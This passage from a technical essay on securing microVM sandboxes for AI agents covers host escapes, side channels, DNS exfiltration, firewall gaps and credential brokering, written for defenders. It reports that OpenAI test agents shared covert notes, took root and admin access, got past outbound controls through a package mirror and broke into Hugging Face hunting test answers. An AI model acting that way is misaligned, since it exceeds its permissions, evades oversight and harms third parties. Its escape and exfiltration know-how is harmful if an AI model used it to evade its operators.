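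PwnEscape is the best evidence that guest code can reach the host. According to The Hacker News, pwn.ai considered Vercel's sandbox better protected than the industry norm and found no mistake in its configuration. Firecracker's small size and choice of programming language did not help, because the faulty code was outside Firecracker.

Leaving something out of the VMM doesn't always remove the risk, as the two networking designs show. QEMU with libslirp handles the guest's packets in an ordinary process and makes normal network connections on the guest's behalf. This adds code to attack, as Dinaburg's agent showed, but an attacker who succeeds first gains only that process. Firecracker has no such library and sends the packets to the host's kernel through a tap. This keeps its own code small, but a flaw in the kernel's packet handling is much more serious. A guest on libslirp probably could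 not have used PwnEscape, because its unfinished checksums would never have reached the host's IPv4 code.

The host's kernel also matters once an attacker controls a Firecracker process. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 4, describes a system that found 948 flaws in Linux that could let an ordinary local program become root, and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,266 per flaw. An attacker can't use these flaws directly from inside a guest, but might be able to from a Firecracker process they control, although the process's system call filter probably blocks many of them.

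A small VMM removes a large group of flaws and makes attackers look for rarer ones. But with a VMM as small as Firecracker, much of the remaining risk is in the host's kernel, and an even smaller VMM would do little to reduce it.

The operator can also give guests fewer ways to send data to the kernel. Guest code in a microVM without a network card could not have used PwnEscape. Many tasks need a network, but a task that only runs calculations on files already in the snapshot does not, and it can return its results through the vsock.

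### Why a revert cannot repair the host

A revert runs on the host and depends on software and files being intact, which can't be assumed once an attacker has root on the host.

The attacker could change the jailer, the firewall rules or the host's kernel. A revert would not undo these changes, because it deletes only the guest's private memory and disk layer. The attacker could also edit the original snapshot on that host. Every microVM later restored from it would then start with the attacker's changes, and each revert would restore them. Firecracker might not detect the edit, because it checks very little of a snapshot.

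An operator who suspects an escape has to take the host out of use and reinstall it from a trusted copy. The operator also has to fetch the snapshots again from storage that the host can't write to, and compare them with checksums kept elsewhere. Any snapshot copies that the host could write to are suspect.

A leak of host memory is a different problem, because it may change nothing on the host. The attacker would still have the data after the machine was reinstalled, so the service has to replace any passwords and keys that could have been in the host's memory, including those of other customers. A leak may also be hard to detect. A guest that sends odd packets for a few seconds and then disappears may leave no evidence outside the network logs.

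A service that suspects an attack from a sandbox should not revert it immediately, because destroying the microVM also destroys the attacker's programs, which may be the best record of what happened. The service can first pause the microVM and save a snapshot. It should examine the snapshot on a separate machine, since restoring it normally could restart the attack.

### Patching quickly

Before the libslirp attack, Dinaburg's host had every update that Debian 12 offered. But a fix protects a host only after developers write it, somebody recognizes that it concerns security, the distribution includes it, and the operator installs it. In this test, the process failed at two of these steps. Debian had not yet shipped the fix for a flaw that had a CVE number, and two other fixes had no CVE number to alert anyone that they concerned security.

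Models make these delays more dangerous, because an agent can read an open-source fix as soon as it is published and work out what was wrong before most hosts have the new version. GPT-5.6-Cyber did this with the unmarked bug in libslirp. It also wrote its own attack for Januscape within about an hour, whereas operators might once have felt safe for a few weeks while no attack code was public. An operator who follows only a list of numbered vulnerabilities will miss some of the flaws that matter.

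Installing a new host kernel usually means restarting the machine, which ends every microVM on it. A service that starts a new microVM for each short task can stop sending work to a host, wait a few minutes and restart it. AgentCore's sessions last up to eight hours, so a host can take that long to empty. For a job like Unni's, which lasts eleven days, the service has to save the microVM and restore it on an updated host. The operator must check beforehand that the snapshot loads correctly on the new kernel. Linux can apply only some fixes without a restart.

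Fast patching would have stopped the Januscape attack and the libslirp escape. It would not have stopped the last QEMU escape, which relied partly on flaws that had no fix, or PwnEscape before October, because no fix existed yet. Patching shortens how long a known flaw is useful to an attacker, but the operator needs another way to limit the damage from unknown flaws.

### One customer per host

An operator can limit that damage by not letting customers share a host. Suppose a host runs 200 microVMs, each for a different customer. An attacker who escapes from one may be able to read the data of the other 199 customers, and an attacker who crashes the host interrupts the work of all 200. If all the microVMs belong to one customer, an attacker who escapes can reach only that customer's sandboxes and whatever the operator keeps on the machine.

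A host may hold keys to the operator's storage, or be able to contact the system that assigns work to other hosts. If either gives access to every customer, an attacker who controls the host can reach other customers even when each host serves only one. The operator therefore has to give each host only the keys for its own customer, and treat requests from the host as possibly hostile.

Customers who use the same host at different times also have to be separated. If the service reassigns a host after one customer leaves, any undetected change to the host will still be there for the next customer. Reinstalling the host between customers prevents this but takes much longer than restoring a microVM.

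The main drawback of giving each customer a separate server is unused capacity. A customer who runs one sandbox for ten minutes a day would occupy a whole server, and customers could no longer share one copy of a common snapshot in memory. Few services could offer this at the price of a shared sandbox. A separate server makes more sense for customers who run many sandboxes at once or whose data would be very valuable to an attacker.

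A cheaper compromise is to group customers by risk. New and anonymous accounts, which attackers can most easily use to send hostile code, can share one set of hosts, while established customers use another. This would reduce the number of likely attackers on a host but not remove them. Anonymous customers would still be exposed to one another, and a prompt injection could still make an established customer's agent attack other customers on the same host.

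## Leaks and interference through shared hardware

Guests on the same host share its processor, memory and disks, even if none can escape its microVM. One guest's activity affects how quickly this hardware responds to the others, and an attacker can sometimes use these timing differences, called a side channel, to work out another guest's data.

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that compares an input with a secret one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so the reply takes slightly longer when the first few characters are right. If the secret is eight lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26^8, or about 209 billion.

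Two guests don't even have to exchange messages to affect each other:

| Shared hardware | What it does | How one guest affects another |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | keeps recently used data close to the processor | its data pushes out the other guest's data, which then takes longer to read |
| Branch predictor | records how programs' earlier decisions turned out, to predict the next ones | its decisions change the predictions made for the other guest |
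| Hardware threads | let one processor core run two programs at once | the two guests compete for the core and share its small internal buffers |
| Memory bandwidth | carries data between memory and the processor | heavy use delays the other guest's reads and writes |
| Disk | stores files | long queues of requests delay the other guest's requests |

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) runs two programs on one core at the same time. Turning it off doesn't fully separate guests, because they still take turns on the same core and can leave traces in its cache and branch predictor that others can detect. A cloud provider can give a large, long-lived virtual machine its own cores, but this is impractical for thousands of small sandboxes that constantly start and stop.

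### How speculative execution leaks data

A processor often reaches a branch in a program before the data that determines which path to take has arrived from memory. In speculative execution, the processor predicts the path and continues along it. This saves time if the prediction is right; otherwise, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

The discarded work still leaves traces in the processor's cache. For example, a program may check that a requested position is inside a list before reading it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid too. If an attacker then requests a position outside the list, the processor may briefly read a secret there and use it to choose a second memory location to read. It discards both reads, but the data from the second location stays in the cache. The attacker can work out the secret by measuring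 which location has become faster to read.

Attacks that mislead predictions in this way are called Spectre attacks. Another group, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks, leaks data from the small buffers inside a core.

The second page table, which confines a guest to its own memory, doesn't stop either kind of attack. In a Spectre attack between guests, the victim reads memory that it has permission to read. In an MDS attack, the data comes from a buffer that the page table doesn't control.

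### What leaked between microVMs in 2023

*Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Firecracker protects against these attacks. The researchers ran published demonstration programs on a server with an Intel Skylake 4114 processor, directly on the host and in Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0. The two versions gave the same results.

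| Attack | Did data leak between microVMs? | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Medusa, a group of MDS attacks | yes, in most variants | Linux's MDS protection stopped most variants, but disabling SMT alone stopped only one |
| RIDL and related MDS attacks | yes, in many variants | disabling SMT stopped most, and some also needed Linux's MDS protection |
| Spectre-PHT, which misleads predictions about yes-or-no decisions | yes | neither the recommended protections nor disabling SMT was enough |
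| Spectre-BTB, which misleads predictions about where a program will jump | yes, in one of two variants | disabling SMT |
| Spectre-RSB, which misleads predictions about where a function will return | no | Linux's default protections |

One Medusa variant leaked data between microVMs but not between ordinary processes on the host. Weissman and colleagues think the way virtual machines translate memory addresses probably caused this. If so, running the programs in microVMs made the leak possible.

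They concluded that Firecracker adds no protection of its own against these attacks. It relies on the host and guest kernels and on microcode (the processor's updatable internal software) for that protection. Firecracker's use of Rust doesn't help, because these attacks exploit the processor, not mistakes in Firecracker's code.

AWS agreed that Firecracker doesn't provide this protection by itself and planned to update its advice to operators. But it said additional measures protected its own services. AWS Lambda, for example, already ran with SMT disabled.

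The tests show that data could leak between microVMs, but they don't measure how easily an attacker could steal a real customer's secrets. The researchers used victim programs designed for demonstrations and turned off memory address randomization for the Spectre tests between guests. They also kept older microcode, because an update would have disabled a processor feature that some of the attacks needed. A Linux bug that switched off one of the recommended protections probably explains the Spectre-BTB leak.

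Newer processors have built-in fixes for some of these flaws, so the table doesn't reliably show what leaks on a current host. The conclusion about Firecracker is less dated, because defences against these attacks still come mainly from the kernel and the processor.

### VMScape and L1TF Reloaded

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a guest manipulates the processor's branch predictions for the guest's VMM. Linux already protected processes from one another when it switched between them. But a VMM can run immediately after its guest without such a switch, so the guest's influence on the branch predictor remained.

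The researchers demonstrated VMScape on QEMU with KVM. According to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, the attack worked on AMD Zen and older Intel processors, leaked 32 bytes per second and extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. At that speed, reading one mebibyte would take about nine hours, so an attacker has to know which memory to read.

The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists a wider range of affected processors, including several newer Intel generations. It says the flaw particularly affects VMMs like QEMU. Firecracker also runs as an ordinary process alongside its guest, so it needs the same fix. But each Firecracker process serves only one guest and usually holds few secrets besides that guest's data, so an attacker would probably gain less from it than from a VMM that holds disk encryption keys.

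Linux now clears the branch predictor before switching from a potentially hostile guest to the VMM. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical slowdown of about 1%. According to the kernel developers' description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300*, the slowdown is greatest when the processor often switches between KVM and the VMM. In Firecracker, that would mainly affect commands that make many disk or network requests.

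L1TF Reloaded is a more serious attack because it can read another guest's memory. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes how it combines two weaknesses that cloud providers had considered harmless on their own. The first, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), is a flaw in Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation that lets a guest read host data in a core's L1 cache, the smallest and fastest one. The second was a piece of code in KVM that a guest could use to make the processor speculatively load host memory into that cache.

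Cloud providers defended against L1TF mainly by clearing the L1 cache before a guest ran and by using core scheduling, which lets two guests share a core only if they trust each other. But KVM could still run on one hardware thread of a core while the attacking guest ran on the other. The guest could make KVM load data into the cache on one thread, then read that data from the other thread before the cache was cleared.

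Hertogh and colleagues tested the attack on three systems, with the permission of both cloud providers and on machines that no other customer was using:

| System | What the attack read |
|---|---|
| A local server with ordinary KVM | another guest's data, including a web server's private key |
| Google Cloud N1 | another guest's data, including a web server's private key |
| AWS C5 | host data that wasn't sensitive, but no data from other guests |

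AWS's hypervisor keeps guests' sensitive memory out of its own reach, so the attack couldn't load that memory into the cache. Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' guest data was not at risk. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000 and added a similar defence. The researchers wrote a fix that removes the vulnerable code from Linux, and both companies installed it.

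These weren't tests of Firecracker, but Firecracker normally runs on ordinary KVM, so the local test is relevant to operators with their own servers, who can't assume they have AWS's additional defence. Disabling SMT and clearing the L1 cache every time a guest resumes would prevent a guest from reading anyone else's data through L1TF.

On Google Cloud, stealing the key took 15 hours on average while other programs created realistic background activity. That is longer than an AgentCore session can last, but much shorter than Unni's eleven-day job. Discarding microVMs quickly can therefore interrupt a slow attack, but it doesn't prevent a faster one.

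An attacker might also learn what kind of program a neighbour is running without directly reading its memory or seeing its files or keys. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites research that used changes in processor frequency to identify activity in several kinds of sandbox, including Firecracker.

Reliable attacks of this kind are hard to build, even for a model, as the agent's failed attempt in Dinaburg's test suggests. But Hertogh and colleagues show that a skilled team can build one.

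### How Firecracker advises operators to set up a host

Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* covers hosts that run code from several customers. The project once removed its advice to disable SMT, and Derek Manwaring later restored it. Weissman and colleagues list most of the other measures below.

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disable SMT | two guests running on one core at the same time | up to 30% of the processor's computing power, according to a 2002 measurement |
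| Disable merging of identical memory pages | guests learning about each other's memory from timing | the memory that merging would save |
| Disable swap, or use secure swap | guest memory remaining on a disk after the guest has gone | less room when the host runs short of memory |
| Update microcode | attacks for which the processor's manufacturer has released a fix | varies by processor and fix |
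| Enable the kernel's protections | known Spectre, Meltdown and L1TF attacks | varies, with about 1% typical for the VMScape fix |
| Buy memory with Rowhammer protection | a guest changing nearby data by repeatedly accessing the same memory | depends on the hardware |

Disabling SMT reduces a host's capacity more than any other mitigation whose effect has been measured. In the worst case, a host that could run 200 busy guests could run only 140 with SMT disabled. But that figure is old, and an agent's microVM spends much of its time waiting for the model. If a host runs out of memory before processor time, disabling SMT may reduce its capacity very little.

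The alternative is to keep SMT on and use core scheduling, so that microVMs share a core only if they belong to the same customer. This preserves some of the speed, but L1TF Reloaded showed that it doesn't fully protect the host. Flatcar, which develops a Linux distribution for containers, says software can't completely prevent L1TF and MDS attacks on affected Intel processors unless SMT is off.

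When guests happen to store identical pages, the host can save memory by merging them into one copy-on-write page. Writing to a merged page takes longer because the host must first make a private copy. An attacker can therefore fill a page with guessed data, wait for the host to merge it, and time a write to it. A slow write suggests that another guest has the same data.

The host swaps memory contents to disk when it runs short of RAM. A revert frees the guest's memory but may leave old data in the swap area, so the operator has to encrypt that data or reliably erase it. The same applies to Tide, which saves memory by moving an idle agent program to disk.

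An operator also has to keep checking these settings, because new attacks make old advice incomplete. Linux reports its protection against VMScape and other known flaws in a set of status files. These files can show that a protection is active, but not that the host is safe from unpublished attacks.

These leaks are less of a risk for operators who use each host for only one customer. *AI Code Sandboxes* leaves them out of its comparison because it assumes that one organization runs everything on the machine. But a hostile command could still try to read data from the same customer's other sandboxes, which may contain credentials for different projects.

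### What clones might reveal to each other

Because clones share unchanged memory pages, two clones that use the same page of a software library may also share its copy in the processor's cache. An attack called Flush+Reload exploits this kind of sharing. The attacker removes a piece of shared data from the cache, waits, and measures how long it takes to read the data again. A fast read suggests that another program has used it in the meantime.

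In principle, one clone could use this method to find out which parts of a shared program another clone is running. If an encryption program runs different instructions depending on whether a bit of its key is 0 or 1, observing when they run could reveal the key. Well-written encryption software avoids this, but an agent may install or write software that doesn't.

The host's page cache provides a slower signal, because only the first clone to read a page may have to wait for the disk. A clone that reads a page unusually quickly might conclude that another clone has already used it. But it could tell little about when that happened, and the host may have loaded the page in advance.

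These possibilities follow from how the sharing works. Weissman and colleagues tested separate Firecracker guests, not clones of one snapshot, so their results don't show how well either method would work on clones. Sharing also reveals less here than merging does, because a clone already has the original page's contents and doesn't share the pages that other clones have changed.

An operator can reduce the risk by giving each customer a separate copy of the memory file. In the earlier example, 200 clones of a 512 MiB snapshot each changed 20 MiB and needed 4,512 MiB in total. If they belonged to 20 customers, separate copies would raise this to:

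(20 × 512) + (200 × 20) = 14,240 MiB

That is about three times as much memory, but far less than the 102,400 MiB needed without any sharing. The extra memory seems justified where customers handle encryption keys or other valuable secrets.

### Slowing down the neighbours

A guest can also make its neighbours' commands very slow, without learning anything about them, by using too much of the host's processor, memory or disk. *Attacks are Forwarded* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen even when each microVM has resource limits, because the host does some work on the guests' behalf.

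The tests ran containers inside Firecracker 1.1.0 microVMs on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and on an AWS server with 192 GB. No other customers used the AWS server.

| What the attackers used up | Attacking containers | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory for data waiting to be written to disk, on the desktop | 1 | disk performance fell by 86.7% |
| The same memory, on the AWS server | 2 | disk performance fell by 70.0% |
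| The same memory, on the AWS server | 10 | disk performance fell by 92.9% |
| The host's table of network connections, on the AWS server | 10 | 50% of test packets were lost |
| Processor time, through an emulated timer | 1 | processor performance fell by 3.3% |
| Processor time, through an emulated timer | 10 | processor performance fell by 75.0% |

The disk attack exploits a normal way of speeding up writes. When Firecracker writes to a guest's disk file, the host's kernel keeps the data in memory and writes it to the physical disk later. On the AWS server, this unwritten data could fill 20% of memory, or about 38 GB. Once the attackers reached that limit, every process that wrote something had to wait for the disk. With an 86.7% loss of performance, a one-minute write would take about seven and a half minutes.

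In the timer attack, a KVM thread in the host's kernel sent timer signals to the guest. Linux counted the thread's processor time toward the host, not the guest's control group, so the cap on the guest's processor time didn't apply to the thread. With enough attackers, these threads used 68% of the host's processor time.

Xiao and colleagues also found a flaw in firecracker-containerd, a separate program for managing containers in Firecracker. Anyone who could send management requests to the program could change the ownership of host folders or empty important files. Its developers fixed the flaw. A command inside a guest can't send such requests unless the operator has given it access to the management system.

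The developers also fixed the Firecracker connection-table problem. They suggested settings that operators could use against the disk and timer attacks, but had not completed fixes when the paper appeared. These results describe a particular setup in 2023, so an operator should test a current host before assuming it has the same weaknesses.

In *Enjoy the Free Lunch, Someone Paid for Us* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues found that guests could still use memory and disk space that the host failed to count. They tested microVM-based containers on AWS, Azure and Alibaba Cloud. An attacker using Firecracker could reduce their bill to about 42% of the proper amount. Across the systems tested, neighbours lost up to 57.1% of their memory bandwidth and 67.06% of their disk throughput.

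### Limits on what a guest can use

Firecracker can limit how many bytes and requests each emulated disk or network card handles per second. Xiao and colleagues recommend using these limits to slow attacks on the host's disk memory and connection table. The guest can't switch off the limits because Firecracker handles the requests itself.

Suppose a host can write 2,000 MB per second to disk and runs 200 guests. To guarantee that they never exceed this together, the operator would have to limit each guest to:

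2,000 ÷ 200 = 10 MB per second

An agent installing 500 MB of software would then need at least 50 seconds to write it, even if every other guest were idle. Most operators will prefer a higher limit and accept some risk that many guests will be busy at once. They can allow short bursts for installations and still stop a guest from writing at full speed for an hour.

The control group caps on processor time and memory, which the operator has to set, don't prevent all interference between guests. A memory cap limits how much memory a guest can occupy, but not how fast the guest reads it. A shared connection table can also fill up even if every guest stays within its memory cap.

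Operators can close these gaps by assigning KVM's timer threads to the right control group, or by disabling the emulated timer if the guest doesn't need it. They should also measure processor, memory and disk use across the whole host, because the guests' counters can miss work done elsewhere.

Agents can slow one another down even if none of them is malicious, for example when a hundred of them start compiling large programs at once. A test with a strict time limit may then fail on a busy host even though it would pass on a quiet one. Evaluators who compare agents should reserve enough capacity for every run, or repeat runs that exceeded the time limit while the host was overloaded.

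## Network access from inside the sandbox

If a command in the guest can upload a customer's data, an attacker can get that data without escaping the microVM or spending hours measuring a shared cache. The guest's separate kernel limits what the command can do to the host, but not what the command sends through the guest's virtual network card.

An attacker could, for example, use a prompt injection in a bug report to tell an agent to upload the project's private files. The agent can read those files because its task requires them, and with an open network it can send them to any server. A command can also use the open network to scan the operator's internal network or attack strangers' machines. If the command finds an access key in a file, it can use the service the key unlocks. According to Vercel, anyone who receives a copied key can keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped.

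An operator could prevent all of this by giving the microVM no network card, but most agents would then be much less useful. They need to copy code from a repository, install packages, query databases and upload results. An agent program that runs inside the guest also has to reach the model, which runs elsewhere. Most operators therefore allow some network access and try to control egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox.

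### From the guest to the host's firewall

Before a command can download from a website, it has to look up the website's address by sending the name to a domain name system (DNS) resolver. Like any other packet, the query passes through the virtual network card to the tap on the host, where filtering begins.

In Vercel's design, the host's kernel redirects DNS queries and outgoing TCP connections to a firewall program on the host. The guest needs no special settings. A command running as root in the guest can't switch the firewall off, because the firewall runs outside the microVM.

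Once the command has the address, it tries to connect to the website, but the connection is redirected to the firewall, which records the address the command was trying to reach. The firewall reads the first message, checks the website's name and address against the operator's rules, then opens its own connection to the website and passes the data along.

The firewall has to accept the guest's connection before it can read that first message. E2B, whose firewall also works this way, warns that a blocked connection can therefore look successful from inside the sandbox, although nothing reaches the destination. To tell whether a site is reachable, an agent or evaluator has to check for a reply from the site.

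### Filtering by address, lookup and server name

The simplest rules allow or block ranges of IP addresses. They apply to any kind of traffic, so they suit a database with a fixed address or an internal network that the guest must never reach. They work badly for ordinary websites, whose addresses often change. Many websites also share addresses because they use the same content delivery network (CDN), a company's worldwide set of servers that delivers its customers' pages. An address rule can't allow or block one of these websites without doing the same to the others at that address.

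A DNS filter answers lookups only for approved names. It can't stop a command from connecting directly to an IP address, so the operator also has to filter connections.

DNS lookups can also leak data. When a resolver has no cached answer for a name, it sends a query to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who runs such a server receives the names that the guest looks up and can put instructions in the answers. A name can be up to 253 characters long, so a typical access key fits into a single lookup. Blocking the connection that would normally follow doesn't prevent the leak, because the lookup has already sent the key to the attacker.

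Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* says that domain rules restrict DNS lookups as well as connections. But if a customer permits only IP address ranges, the guest can look up any name, even when all those ranges belong to a private network. Code in the guest could then send data to an attacker through those lookups.

The third method uses the server name indication (SNI), a field in TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. One server may host many websites, so a program names the one it wants in its opening message, before the encryption starts. A firewall can read this name without decrypting anything, but it can't read the encrypted request that follows, including the page requested and any data sent.

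The encrypted request names the website again in its `Host` header. In domain fronting, a program puts an approved name in the opening message and a different one in this header. If both websites use the same CDN and the CDN accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a website the operator never approved. Many providers reject such requests. Vercel's firewall doesn't prevent them by default, but an operator can have it decrypt traffic to a particular domain and overwrite the `Host` header. Operators can also approve only names whose servers host nothing else.

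Some traffic has no server name. SSH, a common way to log in to other machines and copy code, doesn't use TLS, so an operator has to filter it by address.

### What E2B, Vercel and Deno allow by default

All three services give a new sandbox unrestricted access to the public internet by default. Deno, the company that makes the Deno JavaScript runtime, also runs model-written code in microVMs.

| Service | Default access | What a domain rule covers |
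|---|---|---|
| E2B | the whole internet | unencrypted web traffic on port 80 and TLS on port 443 |
| Vercel | the whole internet | TLS connections, including those to Postgres databases |
| Deno | the whole internet | the named host on every port, unless the rule specifies one |

This default spares new customers from failed installations. But a customer who assumes that "sandbox" means restricted network access will have no control over outbound traffic, even though the kernel is well isolated.

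When an E2B customer permits at least one domain, E2B also permits traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server, so that programs can look up domain names. This exception covers all traffic to that address, not just DNS. It doesn't appear in the customer's list of permitted destinations, and the customer can't remove it by blocking 8.8.8.8.

A customer can close this gap with a separate setting that names other DNS servers or permits none. E2B also permits all traffic to any server named in this setting, so it recommends a resolver that the customer runs. With no DNS server, approved websites still work if the customer lists their names and addresses in a file in the guest. Almost any public address will work, because E2B routes these requests by name. The customer should also remove the blocked server from the guest's settings, because otherwise each failed lookup takes 20 to 40 seconds.

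Similar settings can have opposite effects on different services. An empty policy blocks everything on Vercel, but updating a running E2B sandbox with an empty policy removes its restrictions. If a destination is on both the permitted and blocked lists, E2B permits it, whereas Vercel's blocked address ranges take priority. An operator who moves from one service to the other could easily open the network by mistake, and should test the new rules from inside a guest.

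### Adding keys outside the guest

Many tasks need a service that requires a key. If the operator puts the key in the guest, any command there can copy it. Credential brokering avoids this by keeping the key on the host and adding it to approved requests as they leave. In Vercel's version:

1. The operator gives the firewall the key and the domain that may receive it. The operator can also limit the key to certain pages or types of request.
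2. The firewall creates a certificate authority for this one sandbox and makes the guest trust it. A certificate authority signs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.
3. A command in the guest sends its request without the key. The firewall answers in place of the service, using a certificate that the guest now trusts.
4. The firewall decrypts the request, checks it against the operator's rules and adds the key.
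5. The firewall opens a new encrypted connection to the real service, sends the request and returns the reply to the guest.

The command receives the response but never has the key, so uploading every file in the guest to an attacker would not expose it. Snapshots of the guest don't contain the key either, so clones can't inherit it.

Other services use variations on this method. Deno puts a placeholder in the guest where a program expects the key, and replaces it with the real key only in requests to approved hosts. This helps with software that won't start without a key. Cloudflare (2026) also creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the authority's private key outside the sandbox. When an operator replaces a secret, Cloudflare uses the new one for the next request, without restarting the sandbox.

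Brokering doesn't work for every program. Vercel can't add credentials to Postgres connections, so a program that uses Postgres still needs the database password. Some programs have their own list of trusted certificates and reject the firewall's certificate. On E2B, the certificate authority can change when a sandbox resumes on another machine. A program that loaded the old certificate before the pause may refuse all brokered connections until it restarts.

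Keys on the host are still exposed to flaws like PwnEscape, and the rules that control where keys can be sent also need protection. In December 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in its sandboxes. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), a malicious update to an agent kit the user had already approved could redirect API keys to an attacker's servers.

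### Misusing a permitted service

Brokering prevents a command from copying the key, but not from using it. If the firewall adds a key that can delete code repositories, a command can delete them. It can also publish private code through the same service or, if the key is for a model provider, run up a large bill. The operator should create a key that can do only what the task requires, and give it an expiry date and a spending limit where the service offers them.

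On Vercel, the operator can restrict a key to certain requests, but a request to an approved domain that matches none of the rules still goes through without the key. A malicious program could therefore use the attacker's own key to upload data to the attacker's account on the same service. To prevent this, the operator has to add a final rule that rejects any request the earlier rules don't match.

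Broad domain rules cause a similar problem. E2B accepts a rule covering all names ending in `.com`, and would then add the key to encrypted requests to any `.com` site the guest is allowed to contact, including an attacker's.

A service can also return the key to the guest, since some websites repeat parts of a request in their reply. OpenAI lists "bearer reflection" among the ways its agents captured credentials in the July 2026 incident. Operators should check whether a service does this before letting the firewall add a key to requests for it.

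An operator can go further by sending requests through a proxy that examines their contents. Vercel suggests using one to remove sensitive data, scan downloaded packages or apply different permissions to each user. But a proxy can only enforce rules that somebody has thought of, and a request to save a file may look the same whether it contains the user's results or a stolen document.

### AIR's finding about Vercel

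In October 2026 the security startup AIR showed that an approved server could pass data to an unapproved one. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the attack in general terms. A command in the sandbox sends the approved server a specially made certificate, and the server contacts the attacker's server while processing it. The data leaves the sandbox without the sandbox connecting directly to the attacker.

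The network filter failed, but AIR did not break out of the microVM or read another customer's data. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix and did not yet know how the fix would work. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, but couldn't rule it out.

Smalley calls this a flaw in Vercel's filter, but the approved server's behaviour matters at least as much. Any firewall that checks only where the guest connects would have difficulty detecting what that server does next. Other sandbox services may therefore have the same weakness, although AIR's published finding concerns Vercel.

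### DNS leaks from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore's Code Interpreter tool runs model-written code in a microVM. AWS originally advertised the tool's Sandbox network mode as "complete isolation". In March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust (2026) reported that code in this mode could still make DNS queries. The researchers used these queries to send data out and receive commands, which let them control the sandbox interactively from outside.

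An attacker would first need to get malicious code into the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes how instructions hidden in a file could do this. The researchers also retrieved data from other cloud resources, so the damage depended partly on what the customer had allowed the code to access.

On April 7, Ori Hadad of Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a separate investigation, *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026). It also demonstrated a DNS channel out of AgentCore's sandbox, and it found exposed credentials. Both investigations bypassed the network isolation without exploiting a flaw in Firecracker.

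By April 22, AWS had closed the channel, and BeyondTrust updated its report to say that attackers could no longer send out data this way. A later test published on haitmg.pl tried the same method in each of AgentCore's network modes. AWS had tightened Sandbox mode considerably. Public mode was open, and the mode that connects the sandbox to a customer's own private network still leaked data unless the customer had added a DNS firewall. Without that firewall, a customer who chose a private network for safety could have been less protected than one who used Sandbox mode.

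### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In the most serious published case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in began with a service that was supposed to make network access safer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability.

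According to OpenAI's technical report, each test ran in its own container, and the containers ran on virtual machines. The report doesn't name the virtual machine monitor. The containers had no direct internet access, but many could install software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy as a mirror, which fetched packages from public libraries so that agents didn't contact those libraries themselves.

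The mirror was therefore connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. In May, during earlier training runs, some agents had tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material and failed, but by May 26 others had succeeded. Agents in separate sandboxes also began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. OpenAI had given them a shared account that could write there, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this.

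In late June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and by July 4 their heavy use had made it unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared account from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet through the rebuilt service.

On July 9, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machines running their containers. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, and it reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

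The agents were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their shared notes were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' access keys in a public dataset there and shared them with the others.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's dataset-processing machines. From there, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events.

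OpenAI later found that its agents had run code on 41 of these processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets.

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity the day before. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning, and staff traced it to one of these tests but let the test continue.

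A microVM around each test might have prevented the agents from gaining root access to the underlying machine. It would not have closed the route through Artifactory, which agents were already using the day before. The separate network controls blocked the direct connection as intended, but they couldn't stop a permitted service from connecting on an agent's behalf.

To address both problems, OpenAI required microVMs for all workloads in this research environment, blocked all outgoing access at first and removed Artifactory. Its new design has independent network controls at the sandbox and around the wider cluster. OpenAI also reported the flaws to JFrog. According to Willison (2026), the notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight numbered vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

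These agents were unusually capable and persistent, and they ran without the instructions and checks that OpenAI gives its products. In a later test with the production setup, OpenAI found that attempts to compromise infrastructure fell to less than one percent of the earlier rate. A repeat with an ordinary coding agent is therefore much less likely, but a sandbox service can't assume that its customers use such a setup.

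### Less access, and what it costs

Operators have several ways to reduce access without giving it up entirely:

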